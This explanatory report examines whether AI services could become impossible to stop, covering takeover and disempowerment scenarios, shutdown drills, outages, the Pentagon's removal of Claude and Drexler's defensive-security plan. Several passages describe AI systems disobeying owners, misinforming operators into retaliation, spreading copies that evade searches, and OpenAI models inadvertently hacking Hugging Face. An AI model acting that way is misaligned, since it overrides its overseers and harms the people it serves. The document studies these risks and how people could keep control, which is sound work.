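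Early in the second year, the organisations get the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, partly by sending lethal drones to some of the leaders. Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one could become 60 million in ten days if materials allowed. The three organisations divide the planet among themselves and fortify their sectors in case of war with one another.

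This explains the defences better than the slow versions do, since defences built against a rival also work against people. A united humanity would probably lose its ability to intervene around the start of the second year. But these organisations infer secrets, influence public opinion and run research programmes to increase their own power, so they are agents by almost any definition. The story shows how a large group of agents might become unstoppable with no single one in charge, which is a different danger from a world of services with no agents.

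Programs much simpler than AI services outpaced people in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators published a joint account that September. Share prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

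In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes because the firms that usually buy and sell them had withdrawn. Some trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, and roughly a trillion dollars of market value had briefly disappeared. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3:00, and the Dow ended the day about 3 per cent down. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades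 made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier. US prosecutors later added to the regulators' account of the cause, saying that a trader in London had contributed by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

In this account, no program needed to be designed to crash the market or to have information about the whole market. People were also far too slow to intervene in the 14 seconds of frantic trading. But the crash was easy to stop because every order for these futures passed through one exchange, whose staff had installed an automatic pause in advance. It was also largely reversible because trades are legal arrangements that exchanges can cancel. The effects of services that act on the physical world, or that have no common exchange, may be neither easy to stop nor easy to reverse.

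In Critch's "flash war" story, two countries build systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people decide whether to retaliate, but they have public instructions to do so and the system misinforms them, so the result is the same. A united humanity could disconnect both systems at any time before the false alarm, but once the missiles launch, agreement comes too late. The war therefore becomes unstoppable in the strict sense without any AI agent that wants to survive. However, this depends on people having built the weapons, connected them to the systems, and left them connected.

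### Would it help if every company obeyed its owners?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, questioned Critch's story in the discussion that followed. He thought the companies were simply misaligned, meaning that they didn't do what their owners wanted. He saw no reason for a company aligned with its shareholders to maximise production. An aligned chief executive, human or not, would explain the danger to the board, he argued, and if oxygen ran short, aligned companies would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories.

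Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that a board can lose much of its control even if the automated chief executive obeys it throughout. At first, the system regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to check less often. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law makes that difficult.

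Small losses can compound. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but its millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is a fair warning against treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned", but the calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. If the board restored full agreement once every hundred decisions, the figure would never fall below about 0.99.

Christiano didn't accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. He considered two kinds of system standard examples of misalignment: one that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and one that won't return the owner's property on request. If every company returns its resources when its owners ask, a united humanity can stop the production web by having all the owners ask. Critch's account of the boards therefore explains how people could fail to agree, but strict unstoppability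 also requires systems that disobey.

The two also disagreed about how much competition punishes a company for serving people. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95 per cent of their income when the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, it falls by only about 31 per cent. More generally, suppose that looking after people lowers a company's growth rate by a fraction *c*. When a rival without this cost has grown by a factor of *G*, the company's size relative to that rival will have changed by a factor of

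*G*^(−*c*)

| Reduction in growth rate | Relative size when the rival has grown 100-fold | Relative size when the rival has grown 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Christiano believed that keeping people safe and comfortable would reduce growth by a few per cent. If so, companies that do it would remain a large part of the economy even after it had grown enormously. But if frequent checks by a slow human board halve a company's growth, the company becomes an insignificant part of the economy. Critch, who like Christiano had no measurements, accepted that supporting people would have little effect on growth in the long run but thought that ignoring human values could give companies a substantial advantage early on. Small advantages of this kind might escape regulators' attention as they add up.

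Critch also expected the production-maximising parts of rival countries to cooperate better with each other than the countries did. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one, since it would lose business by doing so. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Such an agreement is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gains would come at people's expense.

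Another participant thought that governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. These powers already regulated companies for far less serious reasons than extinction. With aligned AI advisers to warn them, they would be few enough to negotiate a slowdown and would have the power to impose it. He added that this could change if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the great powers before they acted. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would lose control over AI by competing with each other until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3 per cent.

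A reader who summarised the debate thought the story needed both poor alignment and poor coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. Another reader, who admired the post, doubted its assumption that firms always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

### Institutions that no longer need people

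Christiano's argument relies on owners and governments acting in people's interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* examines why they do so now and whether those reasons will last. Jan Kulveit wrote it with five colleagues, including Critch's earlier co-author David Krueger. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the influence people have because institutions can't function without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on their ideas. AI could weaken this influence even if people keep all their rights.

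Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from workers. A general strike could cost it most of that $80 billion, so it would be better off granting a reform that costs $20 billion. Now suppose AI companies pay $90 billion and workers pay $10 billion. The same strike would cost the government at most $10 billion, which is less than the cost of the reform. Voters could still demand the reform, but they would have lost one way to pressure a reluctant government.

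People who lose influence in one area can usually use another to win it back. Workers replaced by AI can vote for higher taxes on AI companies, or campaign to change public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence in all these areas at once, with each loss reinforcing the others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. A government that depended on those companies would have reason to protect them. AI systems would produce much of the news and entertainment that people might have used to organise against the companies or the government. The result could be a state that runs efficiently but has no real place for democratic participation, and whose AI-reliant security forces could contain a revolt.

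The paper describes the final loss of influence as effectively irreversible. Its mechanism mostly explains how people lose bargaining power, which they need when someone else refuses to give them what they want. If all of humanity agreed, nobody would refuse, because officials, police officers and company owners would be on the same side as the unemployed. People could then reverse the change as long as the systems still followed their instructions. The mechanism therefore shows practical unstoppability. Strict unstoppability would begin only when the state's or the companies' systems stopped responding to anyone with formal authority over them, and the loss of bargaining power doesn't by itself cause that.

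For the same reason, a world where a few people controlled nearly all AI wouldn't meet the strict test either. Some critics consider this outcome more likely than everyone losing influence. They also expect AI systems to be aligned well enough that their makers can prevent serious lying or tampering with measurements. Another common reply is that people who lose their jobs could live on tax-funded payments and shares in AI companies. But those payments depend on the state, which the paper expects to stop responding to citizens, and shares help only while someone enforces shareholders' rights.

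One defence of the paper is that most AI is developed by companies and states, which already tend to preserve themselves. If AI is aligned with these institutions, and they serve people less faithfully than they seem to, good alignment could speed up the problem. For example, someone who asked an AI adviser how to regain influence might learn that the government needed radical reform, but that the adviser's rules didn't allow it to help.

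### Will people notice and push back?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI needn't be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems so much better that people would have more effective control over their situation. An owner who hires a manager to run her business often gets more of what she wants from it, but she can keep the power to dismiss the manager.

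The same piece asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to notice, whereas the danger of an AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late. That is an advantage only if people can still act on what they notice. In the production web, people see the change for years, and many enjoy the cheap goods.

In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that even perfectly aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective problems in people's favour, though he wasn't certain. He thought the outcome depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also race to make threats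 they couldn't withdraw, or a state with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated deal for fear of losing power later.

He also compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but all the important decisions happen in the city. The monkeys couldn't take the city back even if they all agreed, so this would be strict unstoppability. However, the city is full of people with their own purposes, some of whom don't care about monkeys. The comparison therefore assumes the independent agents that bounded services were supposed to avoid.

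The most detailed published criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which approaches the paper from sociology. He argues that the paper includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have since gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier protesters.

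He also doubts that the change would be uniform across the world. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and offers workers more protection, while China's government tightly controls the technology and what people say about it. In Critch's story such differences don't last, because stricter countries have to loosen their rules or lose importance. But this again depends on how much strictness holds them back. A country that gives up 1 per cent of its growth rate can probably remain different for a very long time.

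Jedlička's history is only somewhat reassuring. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had a short-lived effect, and current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. He also expects other people to oppose resistance. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others whose income depends on the industry could form a bloc of "AI loyalists" with money and political power. The conflict would then resemble the one in Critch's version with automated banks, in which a government trying to close the services would have to fight some of its own citizens.

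## Could people shut the services down if everyone agreed to?

The strict test is whether people could stop the impact of AI services if they all agreed to. A civil war over the services would show only that people disagreed about stopping them. Critch and Krueger call AI prepotent only if people are unable to "reverse or stop" the change it causes. Because of the word "or", AI isn't prepotent if people can halt the change, even if they can never restore what it has already altered. Halting the change can take more than switching off the services, and turning it into a different change doesn't count.

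### What a stop would involve

The online shop's loop could survive the loss of one supplier by calling another, as long as suppliers withdrew independently. But if every supplier agreed to stop on the same morning, every call would fail, even if the shop had three suppliers.

Much of the AI economy would stop in the same way. Data centre staff can turn off the machines or cut the power, and backup generators last only until their fuel runs out. Cloud companies can suspend accounts, which also stops programs their owners have forgotten. Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly all the machines of the time.

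Openly released models are harder to track down, because anyone can download one and keep it on a private computer or a backup disk. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and the test assumes that everyone has agreed not to. Forgotten copies would matter only if the agreement later broke down.

Copies that are already running unattended matter immediately. Suppose ten million machines are running them, and each search of the world's computers misses 1 per cent of those still running. The first search leaves 100,000, the second 1,000 and the third 10. If the copies also spread, so that each becomes *g* copies before every search, the number left after *n* searches is

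*N*(*mg*)^*n*

where *N* is the starting number and *m* is the share that each search misses. The number shrinks as long as *mg* is less than 1. With an *m* of 0.01, the copies would have to multiply more than a hundredfold between searches to keep up. A service that returns one translation doesn't multiply at all, although a composite might if its plans included making spare copies. Repeated searches help much less if they miss the same machines every time, perhaps because nobody has a record of them.

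Cars, drones and factory robots can't always stop safely where they are, so Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a kind of handoff, in which a system passes control to people or to another system. They suggest aiming for a state "from which a human controller can proceed safely". They also warn that a method for handing a car back to its driver might not work for air traffic control, where many people would have to take over at once and coordinate. People would therefore have to shut services down in a particular order. Aircraft would have to land before the software that directs them was turned off, and hospital services would probably be among the last to stop.

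### The internet has no owner

Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example of a machine that has no owner and isn't easy to shut down by legitimate means. People could stop most services without shutting down the internet, because the services run on computers that have owners. The difficulty of shutting down the internet would matter if copies of a service were spreading through it to machines that nobody could identify.

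*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers a hypothetical AI system that has spread around the world, can function without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. The paper assesses three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

| Measure | What it might achieve | What it would cost |
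|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Uncertain damage to computers, because buildings weaken the pulse; possibly more to power grids | Massive damage to infrastructure that people need, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| A global internet shutdown | Slower spread and poorer coordination between copies, which would keep running | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry |
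| Specialised AI that takes over the rogue system's computing resources or hunts it down | A more targeted attack, but with unproven tools | A risk of losing control of the new tools too |

Vermeer gave some idea of the scale of these measures but didn't estimate their cost. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 explosions. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. He thought disconnecting all the exchange points and cables would probably be infeasible even with generous resources and international cooperation, although disabling the busiest ones would cause serious disruption. He concluded that none of the three measures was likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and try hard to prevent one.

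Universal agreement would remove some of these obstacles, because no country would retaliate and network companies abroad would cooperate. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thought might be better when people can identify the targets. A united humanity would mainly use these measures. Vermeer also imagined the opponent as an agent that looks for new routes when people block the old ones, which a translation service doesn't do. His findings are most relevant to a later stage, when copies run on machines that people can't find and no longer depend on people for power or repairs.

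### Halting is easier than reversing

After the flash crash of 2010, exchanges could cancel thousands of trades, but physical changes are often much harder to undo. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as a success of international coordination. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, and countries agreed in 1987 to restrict them. Production has since almost ended, but the gases remain in the air for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

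Suppose AI services have built thousands of factories that poison the surrounding land. If people close the factories, the poisoning stops, so the services weren't prepotent, even if the land stays barren for centuries. Now suppose a service has released an engineered microbe that spreads through the oceans and kills the plankton. The microbe would keep spreading even if people switched off every computer on Earth. If they also had no other way to stop it, the service would have been prepotent despite obeying every order to shut down.

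Bounded tasks limit how long a service acts, but they give little protection against effects that continue after it stops. A service could release a microbe and never run again, and the microbe could still spread.

### When stopping becomes deadly

Stopping a service can also cause harm. Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid. If it obeyed one person's decision to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. They add that larger failures of this sort might one day threaten humanity's existence.

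A simple model shows how this danger could grow. Suppose that people can supply all their essential needs without AI when they start to rely on it. Their unused capacity then shrinks by 5 per cent a year, as experienced workers retire and firms under competitive pressure scrap their old equipment. After *t* years, the share that remains is *e*^(−0.05*t*). If survival requires 60 per cent of the original capacity, a sudden and complete stop becomes deadly after

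ln(1/0.6)/0.05 ≈ 10 years

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Capacity lost each year | Years if survival needs 80% | Years if it needs 60% | Years if it needs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 26 | 60 |
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 12 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and real capacity isn't a single quantity. A country with plenty of farmers could still be in serious trouble if nobody knew how to run its water system. But stopping the services can become deadly even if the services themselves don't change. Critch and Krueger allow for a similar possibility, in which an AI system becomes impossible to survive because people have grown less able to control it or withstand its effects, for example after a war.

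Read literally, the definition counts people as able to stop the services even if that would kill many of them, because it sets no limit on the harm and supposes that everyone agrees, including those who would die. On this reading, a society past the ten-year mark faces practical unstoppability, since people could stop the services but almost certainly wouldn't. The literal reading becomes strained if a stop would kill everyone, because it is odd to say humanity is able to do that. Critch and Krueger also wanted people to keep "safe and legitimate means" of intervening, and a shutdown that killed millions would hardly be safe.

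Much of this difficulty disappears if people take their time. Under the definition, people agree suddenly, but they don't have to stop the services right away. They could keep the services running while they train workers and rebuild equipment. If their capacity has fallen to 40 per cent of the original and they can increase it by 10 per cent a year, they will reach 60 per cent in ln(1.5)/0.1 ≈ 4 years.

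A gradual stop works only if the services keep obeying for those four years and the damage is slow enough to allow the delay. In Critch's production web, companies were using up the oxygen. If people had ten years of breathable air left, they could take four years to withdraw. With only two years left, they would have to stop the worst companies immediately and accept the resulting deaths. The longer people need to prepare for life without the services, the earlier they have to notice the danger.

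### What outages and withdrawals have cost

Nobody has tried to stop all AI services at once, but smaller failures suggest what a sudden stop would be like. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff then had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

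In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage that lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The failure began in the system that directs traffic to one of AWS's databases and spread to other services. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or worked poorly.

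Both failures came without warning, and everyone involved wanted the systems back. The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 was deliberate, with months to prepare. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo allowed exceptions only for essential work with no viable alternative.

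Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a contracting firm estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had already gone back to tools such as Excel to search large datasets.

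Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, and that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon was still using the model in late September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline.

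Some of this delay would disappear if everyone agreed, because some military staff had been delaying on purpose in the hope that the dispute would end. But recertifying and rebuilding systems would still take time. The Pentagon could also give most of Claude's work to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which would be impossible if all the models stopped. The staff who went back to Excel are a better guide to that situation.

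### Do people forget how to do the work?

The 5 per cent in the model is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence for any particular number. One of the clearest measurements comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

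That is a fall of about a fifth in the adenoma detection rate within months, much faster than 5 per cent a year. But the study wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the change. It also doesn't show whether the decline would continue, or how quickly the doctors would regain their skill if they lost the AI.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without help. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of full answers, and this largely prevented the loss. The students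 were learning something new, so the result is more relevant to whether the next generation acquires a skill than to whether experts retain one, though a society needs both to keep its capacity for long.

Critch and Krueger recommended tracking people's attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory so that a widespread decline would be noticed. These measures would be useful, but they could miss the losses that matter most in a shutdown. For example, people could stay good at arithmetic while almost no one is left who can restart a power grid by hand.

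### Keeping a stop survivable

One reassuring reply is that people rarely need to stop everything, because they can replace most services one at a time. If a service for planning deliveries starts to behave badly, its customers can switch to a rival while the services for payments, electricity and medicine continue as before. The Pentagon's experience supports this, although the switch took seven months. Replacing a service works well when the danger comes from one service or company, but is less useful when it comes from how all the services work together, as in the production web, because the replacement would face the same incentives.

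Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects a customer when one fails, but several can fail at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its first fault in about 34 minutes, while some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's owner traced its failure to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies using it. Nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause.

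Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, also had problems that day, and its makers blamed the failures of Grok and Claude. The headline figure in International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* covers only complaints about ChatGPT. If three suppliers are each down 1 per cent of the time, independently, all three will be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. If something they all rely on also fails 0.1 per cent of the time, that rises to almost nine hours.

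Having more suppliers could make a general stop harder to survive. Short outages force people to remember how to work without AI, and customers who can always switch to another model get less practice. Even with rival suppliers, people still need to be able to do essential work without AI.

In the model, keeping some of that ability in regular use makes a large difference. If people permanently maintain half of their original capacity and only the other half shrinks by 5 per cent a year, a sudden stop becomes deadly after about 32 years instead of 10. If they maintain 60 per cent, it never becomes deadly. This would be expensive, because it means employing people to do work that AI could do more cheaply, but it is only necessary for essential work such as pumping water, not for work such as writing advertisements.

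The AWS failure shows how a written fallback plan can fail when it is needed. Akamai, which sells rival cloud services, points out that companies' instructions for switching to backups by hand relied on AWS systems that were also down. Practising a fallback is a better test of whether it works. Critch and Krueger suggest that regular drills, in which AI systems hand control to people, might also keep those people economically involved and mentally active. A realistic drill would have to cut off every AI service at once, including those staff use to look up instructions or call in extra workers.

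Governments could prepare for a gradual withdrawal in a similar way. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world. They want to make an international halt possible before AI becomes too dangerous, but the same preparations would help with services already in use. With a list of the large data centres and the essential services that run on them, officials would know what they could switch off on the first day and which services they had to keep running until enough people had learned to replace them.

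## Could protective services keep the rest under control?

An off switch helps only once people have noticed a danger. In his 2019 report, Drexler hoped that AI services could also prevent dangers, by making the world so secure that even a superintelligent agent with hostile aims couldn't take it over. If he was right, people don't need to make every AI system safe, as long as they build the defences before anyone builds the dangerous ones.

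### Do services come before dangerous agents?

Drexler thought it unlikely that the first superintelligent agent would face a world with nothing comparable to it, as in the usual story of an AI takeover. He expected the ability to build such an agent to come from many separate tools that automate parts of AI research, and people could use the same tools to build services first. Those services could then build a superintelligent agent for anyone who asked, unless someone prevented it, but the agent would enter a world that already had superintelligent advisers and security systems.

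He also doubted that developers would ever confine most of the world's AI ability to a "box", a sealed computer meant to keep an AI from escaping. An AI system is software, so anyone who can run one copy can run many, and can train variants for different jobs. Any dangerous system would therefore exist alongside others of similar ability, and people could use some of them to manage it.

Drexler wrote only that services "will (or readily could)" come first. With language models, general services and general agents have arrived almost together, because an engineer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by adding a short loop. His claim still holds in the more modest sense that weaker systems come before stronger ones. He pointed out that small aircraft crashed before large ones, and he expected developers to meet small surprises from AI before enormous ones. But people need time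 to act on those surprises before the next generation of systems arrives.

Drexler also had a plan for developers about to build a powerful system they couldn't understand or trust. They could go back to an earlier, harmless version and have competing systems search for the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis and playing Go. That program would be too short to contain facts about people or institutions, so it would have no basis for a plan against them. Developers could then use it to train separate services. The training is the weak point, because a service that learns from most of the internet picks up the knowledge that the search removed.

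### Enormous ability and unmatched ability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described six "superpowers" that an AI agent might have, including hacking, strategic planning and technology development. An agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Drexler contrasted this with a "supercapability", which only has to be enormous by present standards. For example, a system that designs machines better than all of today's engineers combined has a supercapability, but it has no superpower if twenty other organisations run equally good systems, because it then accounts for only about 5 per cent of the world's best engineering.

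This matters for prepotent AI because people can use their own AI services to stop a change. An agent that could outdo all human experts combined might still lose to human experts who have AI services as capable as it is.

However, Drexler accepted that one developer could gain a wide lead if tools it kept to itself made its progress accelerate steeply. Suppose the leader starts with a tenth of the others' combined ability and doubles its own every three months, while theirs doubles every six. It would match their combined ability after about 20 months. A government could create such a gap by classifying a breakthrough in chip design, since a rival that stole the software would still lack the machines to run it well.

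Comparable ability also protects people better against conquest than against destruction. A group has to overcome everyone else and stay in power to rule the world, but it can spread a plague by getting past the defences once.

### Four steps towards a secure world

Drexler's plan begins with a rehearsal, long before any real attack, in which some AI systems would design attacks and others would design defences. The simulations would favour the attackers wherever the physics was uncertain, but give the defenders far more resources. The exercise would continue until the defences blocked every attack by a wide margin. To be thorough, the designers would have to consider nearly every weapon anyone could build.

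The next step is to install the winning defences early, with more equipment and computing power than they should need. After that, a surveillance service would work out the most that each untrustworthy person, group or AI system could physically do. Finally, an enforcement service would act before any of them became a serious threat.

For example, a surveillance service could estimate from a laboratory's machines and supplies how much DNA it could make in a month. The enforcement service could fit the synthesiser with a lock that blocked dangerous sequences, without having to close the laboratory. Drexler thought crude security would need harsh restrictions, but good design would allow milder ones.

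The plan doesn't depend on knowing an AI system's goals, because the limits apply to what it can physically do. Drexler also hoped to avoid the security dilemma, in which a country's defences frighten its neighbours because it could use the same weapons to attack them. He imagined impartial services that could protect people without threatening anyone.

He preferred this to letting one agent with good values run the world. He thought it impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build an agent that they would trust with the job. Powerful countries would also probably attack such a project before it succeeded.

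### When attack is cheaper than defence

The rehearsals might show that defence requires far more resources than attack. Suppose hostile groups control 1 per cent of the world's AI and industrial capacity. If countering each unit of attack takes 20 units of defence, defence would use 20 per cent of that capacity. If it takes 100 units, defence would require all of it, including the attackers' share.

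Attackers have this kind of advantage in software because they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one that remains.

| Share of flaws the defenders fix first | Chance that the attacker finds a remaining flaw |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

AI that finds flaws cheaply could move defenders down this table, but only if people install the repairs before attackers use the same AI. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The newspaper added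 that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

In response to worries about hacking, Drexler said that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. But a computer with a flawless operating system still relies on encryption to communicate, and most encryption depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but haven't proved to be.

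On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

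The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and a replacement already existed. The US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they moved the target date up to the first half of 2027.

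Other organisations will take longer. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the US federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. In Britain, official guidance still gives large organisations until 2035, Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports. Hardware causes some of the delay. Some devices may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government communications, told operators of national security systems to list the vulnerable cryptography they use and plan to replace equipment.

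The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a message has to stay secret for *x* years and its sender needs *y* years to change systems, the old encryption has to hold for *x* + *y* years. If a ministry finishes changing systems in 2030 and its messages must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to hold until 2040.

Officials and researchers disagreed about whether to slow the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it's unclear whether all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar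 discoveries.

So far, this looks like a small success for Drexler's first two steps. Defenders tested the systems early, found the weaknesses and had a replacement ready. Two companies made the discoveries separately, which fits his expectation that no single developer would be far ahead, but it also suggests that others could make the same discoveries. Even in this favourable case, years will pass between finding the problem and replacing the last vulnerable device. Against an engineered microbe, defenders might have neither years to respond nor a replacement ready.

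### Who would agree to it, and who would have access?

Drexler set aside what he called "thorny" questions about human preferences and politics to describe the secure world. Those questions are hard to avoid, because a country that built a worldwide security service with overwhelming resources would frighten its rivals even if its intentions were peaceful. They might attack the service before it was finished. Drexler raised the same objection to putting one agent in charge of the world.

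If countries built a surveillance service together, they would have to agree on what counts as a threat. A fleet of 100,000 delivery drones could carry medicine or explosives. The service could calculate how much the drones can lift, but governments would have to decide how many drones anyone may own, and each would want a limit that suits its own industry and army.

The services would also be available to people who mean harm. Drexler acknowledged that, without restrictions, advanced AI would let people build systems that were radically unsafe or served abhorrent purposes. If a billion people have access and one in a million wants to cause mass deaths, the defences have to stop 1,000 people. Restricting access would reduce this number, but it would give those who kept access great power over everyone else.

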